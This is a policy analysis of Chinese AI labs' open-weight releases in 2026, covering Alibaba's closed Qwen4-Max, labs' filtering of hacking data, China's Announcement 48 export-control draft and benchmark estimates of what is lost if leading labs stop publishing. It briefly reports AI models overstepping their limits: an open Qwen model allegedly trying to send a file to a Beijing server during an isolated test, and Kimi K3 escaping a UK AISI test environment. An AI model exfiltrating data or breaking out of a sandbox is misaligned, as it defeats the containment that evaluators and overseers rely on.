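Alibaba had the same revenue targets in August, when it published Qwen3.8-Max, so they can't fully explain why it changed course again. Security concerns had grown in the meantime. Stan reports that the Canadian AI company Cohere alleged in October that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Alibaba left data meant to improve attack skills out of Qwen4-Max's training and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A wish to limit misuse would also explain why it promised to publish only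 smaller models. But Moonshot and Tencent removed similar data and judged that they could then publish. *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the Straits Times report on the launch, describes the new security measures but doesn't link them to the decision to keep the weights closed.

The Chinese government's export-control proposal of 16 October, Announcement 48, may also have led Alibaba to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max. Alibaba sells access to the model from data centres in Singapore and Virginia, so it presumably doesn't believe that foreign customers are already barred from using it. Withholding the weights lets Alibaba cut off foreign access if the rules become stricter, which it couldn't do after publishing them. But similar talk of restrictions in July didn't stop Alibaba from publishing Qwen3.8-Max in August, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro after the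 October proposal.

The closure is weak evidence of government pressure, because Alibaba had already closed four of its five earlier Max models since 2025. Suppose there was a 30% chance beforehand that the government was pressing Alibaba to close this model, that such pressure would certainly have succeeded, and that Alibaba had an 80% chance of closing it without pressure. Seeing it closed then raises the estimate of government pressure to only about 35% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8)). Someone who wrongly thinks that closed flagships were new for Alibaba might put the chance of an ordinary commercial closure at 20% and arrive at 68%. The estimate should be somewhat above 35%, because the most recent of the earlier models was open.

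The main cause is therefore probably commercial, though regulation may have settled a decision that already made financial sense. In July, Webster suggested watching for closed-only models from labs that had previously published their best. Qwen4-Max technically fits, but only because Alibaba had published its best model once, in August. A closed flagship from Moonshot or DeepSeek would be much better evidence of a change in policy.

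### Removing hacking skills before release

Labs can also publish a model but try to leave out a dangerous ability. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity-related data at two stages of training. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. No outside body had verified these results.

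The reduction is modest. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeded on 81% of tasks and did better than the previous model, K3. Attackers can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), compared with 90.5% for a single attempt with the unrestricted version. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks.

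Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test, while the published version falls below it. By that comparison, Moonshot met its aim. But whenever someone publishes a more capable model, the same standard would allow Moonshot to release a stronger one too. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledged the model can still find security flaws, though less well than other advanced models.

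K3 had given Moonshot reason to be careful. It broke out of a testing environment at UK AISI, the British government institute that tests AI models, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. It did not try to break into other companies' websites, but researchers said the incident showed that the model lacked cybersecurity controls. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found K3 significantly less capable than the newest models with strong hacking skills.

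Tencent restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, it excluded material on writing code that exploits flaws, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (having specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses). Sunil and Baptista, in a report of the same title, add that Tencent's own specialists found no sign of higher hacking risk and no meaningful help with harmful biological experiments. Tencent hasn't reported how an unrestricted Hy4 would have performed, so its filtering is harder to judge than Moonshot's.

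Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had already used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

Ding and Anderson connect the labs' restraint to the government's October proposal, but the proposal probably wasn't the only cause. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro a week after the proposal appeared, which was hardly enough time to choose the data, train the model and test it. Z.ai had already taken its precautions with GLM-5.3 in August. The labs may have anticipated the rules after the ministry's meetings in the summer, but they also had their own reasons. A serious attack traced to an open Kimi model would be very bad for Moonshot shortly before a stock market listing.

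### Short delays

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after the API launch. During such a delay, a lab can see how people misuse the model and block them, and outside experts can test it before the release becomes irreversible. The British and American institutes tested K3 in July, before its weights were published.

Even before it announced any limits on hacking, Moonshot had waited eleven days after launching K3 to release its weights, so the delay was not a new precaution. Alibaba took about a week with Qwen3.8-Max, and Hy4's weights followed its launch within eighteen days. A delay is also good for business, because it makes the lab the only seller for a short time. A week or two is enough to find an obvious problem but rarely enough for thousands of organisations to repair their software.

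### Why users may be able to restore the ability

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data usually works better than teaching a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. A model trained to refuse can still answer those requests once users remove the refusals. If the material was never in the training data, users have to teach it to the model, which takes more data, skill and computing power.

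Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the model probably kept much of what K3 had learned before Moonshot filtered the data. It is also still very good at programming, and much of the knowledge needed to find and fix a flaw also helps to exploit it. Tencent and Alibaba face the same difficulty because they deliberately kept defensive data. Users who train these models further would be building on related skills the models already have.

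One well-funded group could undo the filtering and share the altered weights, as with other safeguards on open models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no existing method can eliminate the risk.

Attackers may not need Moonshot's model, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is already available and easier to run. Moonshot keeps attackers from using a more dangerous model by withholding it, but this has little effect on what they can already do with DeepSeek's.

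Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. If an organisation repairs a flaw before the weights come out, further training of the model can't make that flaw exploitable again. The protection covers only the flaws that Z.ai found and the organisations that acted on the warning in time. Anthropic has a similar aim with Mythos Preview, which it offers to selected organisations for defensive work, though it keeps that model's weights private.

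## How the Chinese government could stop many labs at once

A government order could bind all the labs on the same day, whereas a precaution taken by one lab leaves the others free to publish. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Chinese officials had spent about a month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, 8 July 2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended.

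Two of the sources said the talks covered both closed and more open models, and two said any limits might apply only to future models. One added that officials had discussed treating leaks or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under China's national security law. ByteDance's presence is consistent with talks that included closed models, since its best models are closed and a rule about open weights alone would hardly affect it.

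Part of the motive was fear of American models. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit flaws in Chinese software. The US government had also just shown how quickly a state can shut off a closed model. In June it barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nobody can recall published weights, so a Chinese limit on open models has to take effect before release.

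Reuters could not learn what form the limits would take. In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers for open-source AI, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Developers of basic tools would only have to file them with the authorities. More advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. The government's own proposal in October was milder.

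### What Announcement 48 covers

In Announcement 48, issued on 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. They also ordered companies to register any export of those 40 technologies until the revised catalogue takes effect. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) warns clients not to confuse the registration duty, which has applied since 16 October, with the bans and licences, which were only a draft for comment.

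Beijing has used the catalogue on software before. In 2020, it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American assets, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

Six of the 23 AI entries are outright bans. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the annex, describes what they cover:

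- AI that generates malicious code, adapts it and evades detection well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal class of data
- high-performance AI agents for use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- highly accurate systems for checking whether content in China's cross-border data is synthetic

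Exporting anything covered by the other 17 entries would require a licence. These entries include software that finds security flaws, some designs for AI and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 accelerators. The entry that matters most for open weights covers the "core technology" of large models, meaning the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods that speed up training or inference. It would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten.

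Bloomberg's story reads as if a model had to meet the size test and also be trained on "important data" for the rule to apply. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat these as separate entries, and their reading is more likely to be right because they went through the annex entry by entry. The difference matters because, if both conditions applied, a lab could escape the rule by keeping sensitive data out of its training.

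The ban on malicious-code technology could eventually matter more than the licence rule, because the ministries propose easier treatment for open-source work only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists the abilities that count: generating and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments) and self-replication, all at high success rates. Moonshot's K3 escaped from a test environment at UK AISI, but one escape is far from a high success rate. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a system is mainly meant for sensitive targets. But if officials read the entry broadly, a general model that was good enough at hacking could not leave China under any licence. Labs that weaken a model's hacking skills before release also reduce the risk that the ban will apply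 to it.

### Applying the three tests

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and California's law SB 53 uses the same number. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found that no released Chinese model had reached this threshold by 20 October. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

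By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Z.ai needed about 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or 6.8 × 10²⁴, operations to pretrain GLM-5. A model with the 104 billion active parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have to train on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than five times as many tokens as GLM-5. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro just after ChinaTalk's count, and made it by training K3 further. If K3 took at most 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the further training would have had to use at least four times as much computing as K3 itself to reach 10²⁶. The computing test therefore almost certainly applies to no Chinese lab for now.

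Moonshot clearly meets the size criterion, since K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. The earlier Chinese models that ChinaTalk lists with more than 2 trillion are Kimi K3, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and Alibaba's flagship Qwen3.8, which has two entries. Before K3, the largest Chinese open-weight models were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0. The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026) puts both at 1.6 trillion.

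ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai to cross the 2-trillion-parameter line. That may be right for each lab's largest model. Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ByteDance is reportedly training one of up to 10 trillion. But a lab's strongest model need not be its largest. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, for example, is about a third the size of V4-Pro. Labs also choose how many parameters their models have, so a lab could deliberately stay just below 2 trillion.

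The ranking test is much harder to apply. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations in China and abroad and by large industrial platforms, but the ministries name none of them. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. K3.1 Pro came fourth on Artificial Analysis in October and thirteenth on Agent Arena, so whether it passes depends on which list officials use. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in October. Colville notes that Xinhua and the People's Daily both cite OpenRouter as a sign of a Chinese model's popularity abroad, so officials could plausibly accept its ranking.

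| Lab | Strongest open model | At least 2 trillion parameters? | World top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8T | Yes | Yes on Artificial Analysis, no on Agent Arena |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4T | Yes | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash, 552B | No | Yes, by use on OpenRouter |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, 753B | No | Unclear |
| Tencent | Hy4, 774B | No | Unclear |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 1T | No | Unclear |
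| Ant Group | Ling 3.1 Flash, 560B | No | No known place |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0, 1.6T | No | No known place |
| MiniMax | M3, 428B | No | No known place |

Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, ranked among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks in the summer, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post. GLM-5.3 faces stronger competition, but a high rank on one narrow list would be enough for the tests to cover Z.ai, and the same is true of Tencent and Xiaomi. Of the six labs in the middle count, the tests certainly cover Moonshot and very probably cover DeepSeek. An official could probably find a list that included Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi, and could pick a different one to leave them out.

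According to Akin's summary, a model has to be in the top ten "at the time of export", so a lab that publishes weights on launch day might escape the test because nobody outside the lab has ranked the model yet. Moonshot waited twelve days to release K3.1 Pro's weights, which gave Artificial Analysis time to rank the model first. If the final rules allow this reading, a lab with a smaller model would have a reason to drop the short delay that lets outsiders test the model before its weights are released.

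### Whether a first release is an export

The proposed controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, including K3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek's sparse attention and everything else the labs have published. ChinaTalk points out that this gives the labs a reason to publish quickly, because anything published before the final rules come out stays exempt.

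Unreleased weights are treated differently. In answers to reporters on 16 October, which IT之家 reprinted in full, the Ministry of Commerce said that exports of restricted AI technology through open-sourcing would qualify for "automatic licences and other facilitation measures", and promised that in most cases companies could export as soon as they had reported. The same treatment would apply to overseas computing centres that Chinese companies build and run themselves, joint research abroad and work on international standards.

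This promise makes sense only if the ministry regards a first publication as an export. If uploading the weights made them public and therefore exempt, open-source developers wouldn't need even an automatic licence. The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, which also suggests that a first publication can be an export, because an upload to Hugging Face places a copy on a foreign company's platform. A lab might publish on a Chinese platform first and argue that the weights were already public when they reached Hugging Face, but that argument would be weak if people abroad could also download them from the Chinese platform.

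It is less clear whether the registration rules cover open releases. Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take control of it, and the ministry can add other cases. An MIT licence permits people abroad to use the weights, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register. The form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists the recipient, the destination and the expected price among the details to register. An open release has no particular recipient or destination, and its price is zero.

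Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run faster and more cheaply. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft covers methods for speeding up inference, and DeepInfer supports V4.1 Flash, the top-ranked model on OpenRouter. Colville concludes that nobody can tell whether it would need a licence under the draft. The question is moot for DeepInfer itself because the software is already public.

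### The November releases

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, nineteen days after the registration duty began. When the model launched in October, the business magazine Inc. Russia wrote that it was unknown whether the new rules would cover those weights. It is still not publicly known whether Moonshot registered before publishing them. The same is true of Tencent, which released Hy4's weights later that month, though it may not have had to register, given the model's size. Companies register through an online ministry system, so either could have registered without outsiders noticing.

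The timing of Moonshot's release is more informative. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the company released the weights as it had promised at launch. The wait between launch and release was only a day longer than for K3 in July, before any registration duty existed. Either Moonshot registered with almost no delay, or it did not register and the ministry did not visibly react to the best-known open release of the season.

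The comment period ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue was known by early December. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still called the proposal a consultation draft, but it seems to have been written before the deadline, so it is weak evidence. A long wait would be normal, since the ministry finalised its December 2022 draft in December 2023 and its January 2025 draft in July 2025. At that pace, the registration duty could last until well into 2027.

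### How the licence could become a stop

Under the ordinary rules for restricted technology, an exporter applies for a licence in two steps. Before negotiating seriously with a foreign party, it asks the provincial authorities for a letter of intent, and they have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which takes up to 15 more business days. The two steps can take up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time between them.

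If Moonshot had applied on 23 October, the day it launched K3.1 Pro, an ordinary licence could have delayed the release from 4 November to about 25 December. An automatic licence would have arrived on 6 November, two days after the actual release, if it had taken ten working days. Colville reports that, by the ministry's own account, automatic licences for imported goods usually take that long. China has used those since 2004 but has no procedure yet for automatic licences in technology.

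The government would not need a new law to stop the labs. Once the catalogue is final, the ministry could remove open-sourcing from the list of activities that qualify for automatic licences. Every lab above the thresholds would then have to go through the ordinary procedure, which assumes a contract with a named foreign party, and officials could refuse or delay the licence. Colville recalls that in April 2025 the ministry severely disrupted the world's supply of rare earths by processing standard licences slowly, without having to announce a ban.

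Such a change would not cover models below the thresholds, including Ant's and perhaps Tencent's. But the ministry also controls the thresholds. It told reporters that it would adjust the catalogue as technology develops, which it described as a way to remove outdated technology, but the same power lets it add more.

The draft also restricts closed models less than open ones. A company that lets foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website would need no licence. If it puts the model on its own servers abroad, it would need an automatic licence. This is less strict than what was discussed in July, when the talks covered closed models too. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before it wrote the draft. A lab undecided about publishing its next flagship would face the least paperwork if it offered the model through an API instead.

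A separate exemption covers small models, meaning "lightweight" versions that run on a user's device. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" and that calling a model lightweight may not be enough to qualify. Most small Qwen models, which many developers build on, would be far below the size threshold anyway.

### Other powers

China can also act against one company at a time, as it did with Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo it after a security review. Reuters' sources said the authorities had also investigated whether other startups that had moved abroad had broken export control law. Under Announcement 48, a company must register before control of a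 listed technology passes to a foreign party, and ChinaTalk reads this as writing the Manus decision into the export rules. A lab that moved to Singapore to escape a ban on open releases could expect the same treatment.

Officials could also use data law to restrict releases. A model trained on "important data" would need an export licence even if the data never left China. The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft exempts a model if important data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data, provided that the important data don't substantially improve core research abilities in the field, the company takes safety measures and the model doesn't reproduce the data. For GLM-5, which was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, the limit would be 28.5 billion. Labs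 keep their training data private, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an official had a good reason to invoke this entry.

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must also register the service with the cyberspace regulator. Publishing weights abroad doesn't require this registration, but a lab would lose its home market without it, so labs have a strong incentive to cooperate with officials on other matters. China has extended travel limits to leading AI staff at private companies, according to a headline in The Straits Times. These limits can't stop a release, but they make it harder for a team to leave and publish from somewhere else. The state's small shareholdings add little to its power over the labs.

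These tools differ in how many labs they reach. An investigation or a lost registration affects only one company. The catalogue applies to every lab above the thresholds at once. An informal instruction could reach even more labs, since it needs no threshold. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the government can, "through legal or other means", stop Chinese companies from releasing weights.

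### Brake, reserve power or paperwork

The Ministry of Commerce calls the revision routine and says the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export. Global Times, a state newspaper, told its English readers that open-source exports could go ahead once companies had registered. Colville expects that open-sourcing will probably continue much as before in the near term, with officials more interested in monitoring it than obstructing it. ChinaTalk likewise thinks the registration requirement, which is new in this revision of the catalogue, is meant to give the ministry better information before it decides what to license.

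Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors disagrees with the ministry's description. He told Bloomberg that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance" and a signal that Beijing would not remain passive in industries where it has a growing edge. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, supports the proposal for much the same reason. It describes China as shifting from worrying about what other countries might cut off to protecting what it now leads in, and predicts that normal exchange will continue.

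Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. Colville accepts that this is what the rules mean in the longer term. He writes that even if licences are easy to get, the two ministries have gained leverage they could later use to delay, block or channel releases.

The argument that China will actually stop releases depends on what future models may be able to do. Mark Witzke, a scholar of US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that open models were approaching the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, and that China might then decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release, especially in open form. He made this prediction three months before the announcement, so he was not interpreting the draft.

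Webster shows that Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July left the government room to restrict open-weight releases. Xi called on countries to encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing, and some observers took this as a final decision for open weights. But his next point was about strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by urging better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, which predates large language models.

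The ministry's October statement supports Webster's reading. It said the new controls aim to keep AI secure and controllable and to encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing. These are essentially Xi's two points, with security first. The order may mean nothing, but officials clearly saw no contradiction between his speech and requiring a licence for model weights. His words make a general ban less likely in the near future, because it would embarrass him, but they would hardly prevent a ban on one especially dangerous model.

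Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a much more plausible trigger. Such a threat had not changed Beijing's mind by August, when DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were all available for download.

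The reserve-power reading fits the evidence best. If the ministry only wanted records, it would not need to require licences, because it already learns from registration what is leaving the country. If the government had decided to stop open releases, it would not have offered them automatic licences or let the strongest open model yet come out on schedule during the consultation. However, almost any outcome short of a ban would fit the reserve-power reading, which is a weakness. A better test will come when a lab wants to publish a new model of more than 2 trillion parameters under the final rules. A licence within two weeks would support the ministry's account, while a wait of several months, or a refusal for a model that is unusually good at hacking, would support Witzke's.

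## What happens if one lab or several stop

A refused licence, a lost chip contract or a founder's change of mind could each stop a lab from publishing weights. The loss would depend on how good the next-best lab's weights are and how soon somebody matches the missing model. The 2026 releases give rough figures for both.

### How to estimate the loss

The calculation uses each lab's best open-weight score on a given date, all from the same version of one index. If the leading lab had kept its model closed, the best open-weight score available would have been lower by the leader's margin over the next lab. That loss lasts until another lab publishes weights at least as capable, a period called the replacement time. If the top two labs had both kept their models closed, the loss would be the leader's score minus the third lab's score, and so on down the list.

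Multiplying the gap by the replacement time gives a single figure for the loss. A gap of 6 points that lasts five weeks is a loss of 30 point-weeks. This figure is an upper limit, because a weaker release can narrow the gap before another release closes it.

The method's weakest point is its assumption that the other labs would still have published what they did. It also has to account for the lab's own older models, which remain available. These have not mattered much so far. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 44 on the version of the benchmark where K3.1 Pro scored 55. Xiaomi's September model scored about 46, so without K3.1 Pro, people would have turned to another lab's model rather than to Kimi K3.

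### Leaders and runners-up in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 20 April that Kimi K2.6 had pushed the open-weight frontier forward again. Xiaomi tied with it the same week.

Z.ai took the lead in June with GLM-5.2, which was the same size as GLM-5.1 but scored 11 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). The release moved Z.ai from behind MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot to seven points ahead of them. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 57 on 17 July, ten days before the weights came out. In September, Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on a newer version of the index, about a point above GLM-5.3.

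| Date | Index version | Leader | Next labs | Loss without the top lab | Without the top two | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Before 4.1 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, 54 each | DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 | 0 | 2 | At most 4 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | GLM-5.2, 51 | MiniMax-M3 44, DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, Kimi K2.6 43 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 27 July | 4.1 | Kimi K3, 57 | GLM-5.2 51, MiniMax-M3 44, DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
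| Late September | 4.3 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 46.3 | GLM-5.3 45, Kimi K3 44 | About 1 | About 2 | – |
| 22 November | 5.0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Hy4 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33, GLM-5.3 32 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

A dash marks an unconfirmed value. The April limit of 4 is based on GLM-5's February score of 50, on the assumption that the index did not change between February and April.

In April, no single lab's withdrawal would have mattered. In June, Z.ai's withdrawal would have lowered the top score by seven points, but two more withdrawals would have lowered it by only one more, because the next three labs were within a point of each other. In July, the second withdrawal would have lowered the score slightly more than the first, because GLM-5.2 was a good substitute for K3 but no other lab had a good substitute for GLM-5.2. In November, three withdrawals would lower it by 14 points, with Moonshot alone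 accounting for 11.

Only the June and July rows use the same version of the index, so November's 11 cannot be compared directly with June's 7. The gap between two models depends heavily on the choice of tests. K3.1 Pro was about 9 points ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the autumn versions of the old index and 16 ahead on version 5.0.1, though neither model had changed.

The November gap was also a little wider until Tencent released the weights of the final Hy4. Before then, the next lab with a measured model was DeepSeek, 13 points behind.

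### The same exercise on a second scale

Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is at the same time, which puts models tested at different times on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)*, its comparison of large open-weight models, gave these scores on 21 November:

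| Lab | Best large open-weight model | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 327 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 | 324 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 323 |
| Ant Group | Ling 3.1 Flash 1019 | 322 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 321 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 320 |
| StepFun | Step 5 Preview | 318 |
| MiniMax | M3.1-Flash | 318 |

Removing one lab lowers the score by 14 points, removing two lowers it by 17, and removing three lowers it by 18. Moonshot accounts for 78% of the three-lab loss, almost the same share as on the Intelligence Index (79%). The order of the labs below Tencent barely matters. If the next seven labs also stopped after Moonshot and only MiniMax kept publishing, the score would fall by nine more points, less than the drop from losing Moonshot alone.

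The table also shows that StepFun has a general open-weight model, so the loose count is ten. Alibaba, StepFun and MiniMax are all within three points of Xiaomi, which comfortably passes the middle threshold, so the middle count is probably nine rather than six. More labs could fill in for one that stopped than the Intelligence Index scores suggested, but they are all at roughly the same level.

### How long replacement took

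GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model from about 17 June until Moonshot published K3's weights, which Xinhua dates to 27 July, about 40 days later. Moonshot had launched K3 as a paid service about 10 days before that, but it can switch the service off, so the service doesn't replace published weights.

It is harder to date when another lab caught up with K3. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro around 22 September, about eight weeks after K3's weights, and it scored two points higher than K3. But Z.ai had probably caught up already. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* gave that smaller Z.ai model 57 points on 26 August, the same as K3's July score. The comparison is not exact, because Artificial Analysis had changed its grading models and one test in a patch on 6 August. Its page also labelled GLM-5.3-Flash proprietary on 26 August, but Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de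 IA* reports that the weights were open from the first day.

The larger GLM-5.3, which scored a point above K3 in September, supports the earlier date. Z.ai had launched it by the end of August and, according to Xataka, kept a promise to publish its weights two weeks after launch. The weights were therefore out by mid-September, at most seven weeks after K3's, so four to seven weeks is a better estimate than eight. Alibaba may have come close even sooner. It published Qwen3.8-Max around 10 August, and that model is now one point below GLM-5.3-Flash on the Progress Index.

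| Leader | Weights out | Matched by | Replacement time | Gap | Loss in point-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Less than a week | 0 | About 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | By 17 June | Kimi K3 | 40 days | 7 | 40 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | GLM-5.3-Flash or, at the latest, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 to 57 days | 6 | 26 to 49 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 22 September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | About 25 days | 1 | About 4 |
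| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | Nobody by 3 December | More than 29 days | 11 | More than 45 |

DeepSeek's advantage over Xiaomi comes from the November scores. The last column is comparable only between GLM-5.2 and K3.

By these dates, Moonshot alone had the best open weights for 59 of the 227 days between 20 April and 3 December if GLM-5.3-Flash counts as a replacement for K3, or 86 days if only MiMo-V2.6-Pro does. If Moonshot had published nothing from April on and the other labs had behaved the same way, equally good open weights would still have been available for at least three-fifths of that time. This is reassuring about Moonshot's role over the year but much less so about December, because the gap between Moonshot and the other labs has been largest in the 29 days since K3.1 Pro.

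Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, tracks open models on a fixed early version of the Progress Index. On 3 December, his top open model was still K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. If matching it takes as long as the longest estimate for matching K3, somebody will do so by the end of December.

The most likely candidate may be GLM-5.4, which Z.ai announced on 23 November. According to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026), the model runs 28 of its layers twice, which deepens the processing without adding parameters. Z.ai claims that this makes a model of about 750 billion parameters as capable as one with two or three trillion, K3.1 Pro's size. Xataka points out that Z.ai published no benchmark results to support the claim. Z.ai plans to release the weights after it finishes its safety work, but it has set no date. Until it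 releases them, GLM-5.4 would not end Moonshot's lead in open weights, even if the model is strong.

### What the delay means in months

A delay relative to closed models is easier to picture than point-weeks. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or by about 8 points on its capability index. If the leading lab always withheld its weights and another lab always released a matching open model four to eight weeks later, the best open-weight models would trail the best closed ones by five to six months.

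Raschka measures the lag for individual models as the time from a closed model reaching a score to the release of an open model that matches it. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro had been withheld, the 64-day lag would have grown by a day for each day without a replacement, reaching 93 days by 3 December.

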